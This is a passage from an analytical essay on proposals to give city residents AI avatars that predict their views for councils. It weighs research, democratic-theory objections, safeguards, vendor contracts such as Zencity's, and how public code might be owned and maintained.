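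Participants rated these 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10. Anthis and colleagues highlight a figure from a separate questionnaire, in which having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion. On the direct comparison, the agents closed a little over half of it. Participants generally felt that their agents had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

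These ratings measure how people felt about their agents, not how accurately the agents predicted their votes. The agents also interviewed people about each topic first, whereas the avatar is meant to predict Dana's opinion without asking. The study offers some encouraging evidence that people would accept this kind of representative, but little evidence about whether the avatar would save them the effort of forming a view.

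In a separate experiment with almost 6,000 simulated discussions, agents gained influence when instructed to write more or cooperate less. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on four other models. The essay's avatars would avoid this inequality because each adds one opinion to a total, but for the same reason they couldn't persuade one another.

### Losing practice and holding back

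Gilman and Cerveny themselves worry that users will rely too much on the avatar's recommendations. Gudiño-Rosero's closing chapter calls this danger political deskilling, in which people who trust their digital twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting on. Neither text offers evidence that this happens. Most residents don't follow the council now, so they have little practice to lose, and an avatar that explains its predictions might teach them something. The loss would be greater if the few who read the planning reports stopped doing so, because other residents often learn about a proposal's problems from their objections.

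Residents might also tell their avatars too little. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people, Alice and Bob, whose AI representatives make a joint decision. Each representative starts from a default view of what people in general want. It moves towards its owner's real position as the owner discloses more, but disclosure takes effort. The decision is the average of the two representatives' positions, and each person tries to minimise

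(own position − joint decision)² + cost of disclosure

The model assumes that full disclosure is infinitely burdensome, so nobody discloses everything. How much each person discloses depends on what the others want. Chen and colleagues illustrate the model with simple functions. Under these, if Alice wants a decision three units from the default and Bob wants one three units away on the other side, both disclose eight-ninths of the maximum, and the decision lands halfway between their preferences. If Bob wants the same decision as Alice, each relies on the other's disclosure and discloses only two-thirds of the maximum. The decision then lands two units from the default, although both wanted three.

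A city would make this worse, because each person's disclosure moves the average less as the group grows. With the same numbers, if 18 or more people all want the same thing, none of them discloses anything and the AI's default becomes the decision. This is rational ignorance again, except that people avoid teaching the avatar instead of avoiding reading. Chen and colleagues have no human data, and many people enjoy giving their opinions. But residents who won't spend an evening on the council may also be unwilling to spend one training an avatar.

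### Objections from democratic theory

The LessWrong reply that called the predictive profile unnecessary seems to address the essay itself, while the academic critics write about AI and democracy more generally.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, accept that a good AI representative might follow a voter's preferences more faithfully than a politician does, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they want to keep LLMs out of formal decisions. People who lose a vote accept the result partly because they can see how they lost, and nobody can inspect an LLM's judgement the way anyone can check a count. They also value taking part in politics for its own sake. They argue that people change their minds by dealing with opponents, which a prediction from past answers leaves out.

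The objection about losers is weak while the avatars only advise, because the council still takes an ordinary vote. Even at the essay's endpoint, adding up the avatars' votes would be simple, and Dana could check her own. But she would have to trust thousands of predictions about other people, and the result could have been reversed if the avatars were slightly less accurate for one side than for the other.

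Dana can also correct her avatar when she changes her mind, but the system gives her fewer occasions to change it, since she makes her corrections alone and never has to answer the neighbour who needs one of the new apartments. Lazar and Manuali connect this kind of encounter with the general will. Rousseau was warier of it, because he feared factions and thought well-informed citizens would judge best if they didn't confer. On this point, the avatar is closer to Rousseau's view than its critics are.

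In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han question whether people have settled preferences for a system to collect. They argue that people form preferences in groups, through conflict and bargaining. Their example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural organisers and Black barbershops. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while the Muslim coalition, the barbershops and some rural members supported the ruling. Their leaders, who had been meeting for years, negotiated a way to stay together. The next year the coalition helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state Senate with a one-vote majority.

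Avatars trained on ISAIAH's members might have perfectly reproduced their split over abortion, but could hardly have predicted the terms on which the members stayed together, because the members hadn't worked them out yet. This seems to be the most serious objection to the endpoint, since better prediction wouldn't remove it. The objection is weaker against an advisory tool. Farrell and Han admit that most political groups don't work like ISAIAH, and many residents affected by a parking ordinance don't belong to any group that will bargain for them.

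In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell adds the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's point that giving decision-makers information about the public is different from acting for the public and being accountable for it. As long as avatars only inform councillors, voters can still remove a councillor who decides badly. If councillors always deferred, they could answer any complaint by saying they had only followed the voters' own avatars.

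### The proposed safeguards

Gilman and Cerveny suggest having users hear both sides, requiring them to review relevant material before they respond, and pairing the app with citizens' assemblies. None of these safeguards would by itself stop someone from manipulating the system.

If the council takes up 40 items a month and each requires ten minutes of reading, a resident would have to read for almost seven hours a month. Many would give up, and those who continued would probably be even less typical than the app's other self-selected users. The app could instead require reading on two randomly chosen items a month and hide the avatar's prediction until the resident had answered. This would take only 20 minutes and keep people in some practice. It would also let the city compare predictions with real answers, separately for supporters and opponents, at least among the people who used the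 app.

Hearing both sides would help Dana with issues she knows little about, though somebody has to choose the speakers, and a dispute over parking may have more than two sides. It only partly answers Lazar and Manuali's objection, because she can listen to an opponent without having to reply.

Citizens' assemblies meet it better, because their members argue in person and can change their minds. Fulay and colleagues, who include the political theorist Hélène Landemore, likewise say in their shareholder proposal that AI representatives are perhaps best seen as a prelude or complement to assemblies. Farrell and Han would give assemblies only a supporting role, since most dissolve before their members have to live and bargain with one another.

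No assembly could handle 40 items a month, so a city would have to reserve assemblies for the contentious items and leave the rest to the avatars. Gilman and Cerveny don't discuss who would decide which items are contentious, or what a council should do when an assembly and the avatars disagree. They are likely to disagree because the avatars predict what residents think before they have heard the evidence, while assembly members give their views after hearing it.

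## Keeping the software in public hands

Safeguards like these work only if whoever controls the software adopts them, so Gilman and Cerveny base much of their argument on who owns the software.

### The argument from inevitability

Gilman and Cerveny think something like Open Insight is "next to inevitable", so they conclude that even someone who dreads a city run by avatars should help build a public version before a vendor builds one for profit.

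If searchable council records and apps for collecting opinions count as "something like" Open Insight, the prediction has already come true. The avatar also looks likely, since a project at the MIT Media Lab treats citizens as "evolving cognitive models" and simulates how they would reason together about a plan. But automated direct democracy also needs a council that always does what the avatars recommend. Although anyone can write software that predicts votes, a government must choose to make the predictions binding.

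Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, takes a similar view of AI in public deliberation. He expects it to become established in some form, but thinks its risks "do not ordain an inevitable endpoint". Councils may not be eager to defer, either. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, draws on nearly two decades of helping local governments consult residents. In his experience, these governments reliably collect residents' views but seldom act on them, partly because they fear what they would have to answer for.

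This matters because a public version could itself make the endpoint more likely. Some cities that would never buy avatars from a company might accept free ones from a respected institute. Let p be the chance that a city ends up governed by avatars if only vendors build them, and q the chance if a public version replaces the vendors'. Let H and h be the harm done by the private and public versions. For someone who fears the endpoint, building publicly helps only if

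q × h < p × H

If the endpoint is coming anyway, the public version reduces expected harm as long as it is less harmful than the private one. But if the public version raises the chance of reaching the endpoint from 20% to 40%, it has to be less than half as harmful. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim "next to inevitable", which is much more plausible for the software than for the endpoint.

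The choice between a vendor and the public also leaves out several options. A state could forbid vendors to keep a political profile of each resident but let them sell anonymous totals. It could also bar councils from treating predicted votes as decisions. A city could adopt the app but permanently limit it to an advisory role, which Gilman and Cerveny propose as a starting point. They do say technology needs more regulation, but they describe the calls for it as largely fruitless so far.

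Cities have had some success restraining another kind of vendor, Flock Safety, which sells cameras that read licence plates. Columbia Heights, Minnesota, cancelled its contract for 12 of them after residents raised privacy concerns, as Sahan Journal (2026) reported. According to WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026), Cleveland kept its cameras but added privacy protections and limited the extension to six months. But residents can see a camera more easily than a political profile on a server, and one city's refusal doesn't bind other cities. Cities would need limits like these even if they owned the software, since a public body can misuse a profile too.

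### A vendor already in the market

Zencity, a company with headquarters in Tel Aviv and Brooklyn, already sells much of what the essay would give councillors. Its chief executive, Eyal Feder-Levy, describes almost the same problem as Gilman and Cerveny. In the Bloomberg Center for Cities podcast episode *How Cities Can Measure What Actually Matters*, he says that cities judge public opinion by the same ten people who come to every meeting. He says Zencity has 400 cities as customers, with about 200 million residents.

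Zencity's *Beyond the Chat Window* describes an AI assistant that draws on surveys, social media, news and calls to the city's non-emergency line. A user can paste in a council agenda and get a brief on what residents think of its items. Zencity doesn't advertise an avatar for each resident, but it was founded in 2016, so a private vendor was already working on the councillors' half of the problem seven years before the essay warned that this might happen.

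Two contracts support the essay's concern about depending on such a vendor. When Fresno, California, asked for quotes for social media monitoring in January 2022, only Zencity responded. City staff later recommended a three-year deal for $217,500. San Diego may not modify, copy or build on the program under its agreement with Zencity. If the city dislikes how the software sorts opinions, it can ask Zencity for a change or stop using it.

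Zencity sells to city governments, and its assistant also helps staff spot concerns before they become public and coordinate messages in a crisis. The same data can help a council follow public opinion or manage it. Public ownership wouldn't remove the temptation to manage opinion, because the city would own the software.

A dispute in Minneapolis shows that much of the trouble is unrelated to code. In 2023, the city council approved a three-year contract for Zencity to survey residents about the police. Minnesota Daily's *Community advocates and City Council members ask to remove Zencity partnership* puts the cost at $500,000 and quotes a council member, Elliott Payne, who thought the city could do the work in-house. Bob Goonin, an activist with Jewish Voice for Peace, complained that the police department designed, managed and owned the survey of its own conduct. Moving the work in-house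 would satisfy Payne but would not address Goonin's objection, since the police could still choose the questions.

Some opponents also alleged that the Israeli military had used Zencity, which Feder-Levy denied. In December 2025 the council voted to end the contract. According to TC Jewfolk's *Jewish-Owned Zencity Contract Remains Unchanged After Nonbinding City Council Vote* (2025), the vote had no legal effect, and the mayor said that cancelling the contract because of the owners' religion or nationality would be wrong and could expose the city to liability. The company had recruited respondents through social media and web advertisements, so respondents selected themselves, much as users of the essay's app would.

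### What public code adds to an open licence

In its *Service Standard*, the British government already asks teams to publish their code, keep ownership of the new code they write and license it openly for reuse. But a program can meet those conditions and still lack instructions, a way to propose fixes or a maintainer.

Cerveny's Foundation for Public Code developed the Standard for Public Code to fill such gaps. Its *Code in the open* section requires publishing the source code for any policy in use as well as for any software. The Open-Zaak project, which makes a Dutch system for handling municipal cases, has checked its work against an older version of the Standard. According to the project's record, that version also requires the codebase to include the policy on which the code is based. If a council decided that only people who had lived in the city for 30 days could use the app, publishing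 the rule and the code side by side would let a resident notice that the program required 90 days.

The Standard for Public Code's *Welcome contributors* criterion requires a codebase to let anyone suggest changes and to document how its community makes decisions. It also recommends publishing a roadmap and stating who pays for reviewing contributions. The statement about payment probably matters as much as the other provisions. If 20 cities send in improvements, somebody has to read and test them all, and without an agreement, the city that wrote the program pays for that work.

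### What open code leaves unsettled

Both publication rules reasonably exempt fraud-detection code, since cheats could study it. A civic app would need such code to reject fake accounts, so the part of the software that determines whose opinions count could stay secret.

The avatar poses a harder problem. Suppose the published code sends Dana's past answers to a commercial LLM and displays the reply. Anyone could read that code without learning why the model predicted that she would support Ordinance 310. The prediction depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on the data that shaped them. If the company updated its model, the prediction could change even though the public code stayed the same.

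A city could instead choose a model with published weights, run it on its own machines and keep a copy of each version. An auditor could then repeat any prediction, though it would still be hard to explain. Outsiders couldn't fully repeat the work without the residents' answers. The Standard forbids putting sensitive information about users, such as a list of Dana's political opinions, in the codebase.

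Dana also can't tell whether the published program is the one running. A city might run a different version, perhaps just because somebody forgot an update. The version of the Standard that Open-Zaak used lets an organisation show the public which code is behind a particular interaction, but doesn't require it. An outside auditor with access to the servers could compare the published version with the running one.

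An open licence weakens the safeguards that Gilman and Cerveny want. A vendor could take the public code, delete the step that makes users hear both sides and sell a quicker app. Some open licences would require the vendor to share its changes, but no licence that meets the usual definition of open source can restrict what people use the software for. A city that wanted to keep the step would have to require it by law or in its contract.

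The rule on documenting governance does not determine who sets priorities. A codebase would comply even if its governance file gave one agency control over every decision. Residents could submit suggestions, but the agency could reject them all. Publishing the rules does make such an arrangement easier to criticise, a benefit San Diego does not get from its licence.

### From one prototype to many cities

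Gilman and Cerveny place Open Insight within digital public infrastructure, the shared software systems, such as identity or data exchange, that public services run on. They describe how one institution's prototype could become part of this infrastructure. The institution writes a reference implementation, a working program that meets every requirement in a specification and serves as a model for others. Partner governments test and revise it. If it works, it becomes public code, with an open licence, jointly written rules and a roadmap. A "thriving community of public organizations" then maintains it.

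Gilman and Cerveny offer two examples of such collaboration. One is MOSIP, which they say has nearly one hundred million registered users and mistakenly call "India's digital identity service". India's national identity system is Aadhaar, which covers more than a billion people. MOSIP is a separate open-source platform that came out of a university in Bangalore, and other countries, including the Philippines, have adapted it. A platform that several countries share supports their argument better than one country's own system would.

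Their other example is LEOS, a European Commission project for editing draft laws online, which they say is used in the European parliamentary process and among member states. Both projects suggest that governments can share complicated software. But an identity system works the same way whoever wins a vote, and a drafting tool serves the officials who choose it. Open Insight would measure opposition to the councillors who pay for it. They might cut its budget after a month of unfavourable results, a risk that doesn't apply to MOSIP and LEOS in the same way.

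### Cerveny's answer to abandoned software

Gilman and Cerveny say little about what happens if the thriving community fails to appear. By 2026 Cerveny had made that his main subject. In his July talk *Making Things Public*, Cerveny (2026) said that shared projects often end poorly unless a lasting organisation coordinates the work after the first city or two has started using the software. Earlier that year he gave a talk at FOSDEM, a free-software conference in Brussels, titled *The Public Product Organization as a Vehicle for International Collaboration*. Its abstract adds that a project funded by a single institution is exposed to political change.

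Cerveny told the Brussels audience how publicly commissioned open-source systems tend to fail. An administration hires contractors to build a system, often to avoid depending on a foreign company. About six years later something goes wrong and officials look for a support line, but there isn't one, because the contractors worked for the previous administration and nobody still there understands the code. He thinks a wave of such failures made public bodies afraid of open source in general.

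Cerveny's remedy is the public product organization, a nonprofit that owns and maintains one shared product. It would include at least two public administrations that use the software, along with their local development companies, so that it could survive losing any one of them. A members' assembly and directors would choose which tasks on a shared roadmap to do next. Membership fees, government purchases and grants would fund the organization. He wants European countries to recognise this as a new legal form or, failing that, to certify existing nonprofits that meet the criteria.

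Each product would have a common core and local versions. His example is library software, where France and Spain might have different privacy rules and lending periods. What belongs in the core is partly a political choice, and he wants members to debate it openly. For Open Insight, one city might want to hide the avatar's prediction until the resident has answered, while another might fear that this would drive users away. If the members put the safeguard in the core, both cities would get it by default.

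Cerveny's main evidence is Decidim, a platform that Barcelona built for participatory budgeting and other consultations. The city found that it hadn't budgeted for long-term upkeep, so it moved the code out of its administration to an independent organisation with a members' assembly. Cerveny estimates that around 600 municipalities have since adopted Decidim, and says that its funding and governance have held up apart from some "hiccups". He counts replication as the main sign of success. Replication is a fair test of whether software can last beyond its first owner, but it doesn't show how many residents use Decidim or how often councils act on the results. Decidim was also available as a public alternative before 2023, but Zencity still found hundreds of customers.

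Two members may be enough to keep a project going, but probably not to make it affordable. Suppose Open Insight needed five staff at $150,000 each, or $750,000 a year. Two cities would each pay $375,000, about five times the yearly price that Fresno's staff recommended for Zencity. Eleven cities would have to split the cost to bring each share below Fresno's price, not counting what each would pay to run the software locally. Most of the grant-makers Cerveny mentioned are European, so American cities would need to find others.

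The members would also be governments, so residents could influence the product only through the city that pays the fee, and that city has an interest in what the app reports. Cerveny's plan gives the software the stable owner it badly needs, but it does less to address the complaint Goonin made in Minneapolis.

Even if the software has a good owner, each city has to judge whether it works. Weinberg concludes that public institutions currently lack the staff, purchasing rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks to govern AI in public deliberation. They issue loose specifications that vendors interpret to suit themselves, and they often give up or barely use their right to inspect the algorithms. AI tools for deliberation also have no established certification, whereas election technology has international monitoring norms.

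Weinberg shares the essay's preference for publicly governed open-source platforms. He would also have independent testers check that AI summaries preserve minority views about as well as human summaries do, and would disqualify tools that fail. Participants would see and correct the summary before it reached decision-makers. These checks would apply to Zencity as much as to public code, and a city could start asking for them now, but a small city is unlikely to have anyone who can run them. A public product organization could hire specialists for all its members. Because it would be testing its own product, the members would still need to pay an outside auditor for the final audit.
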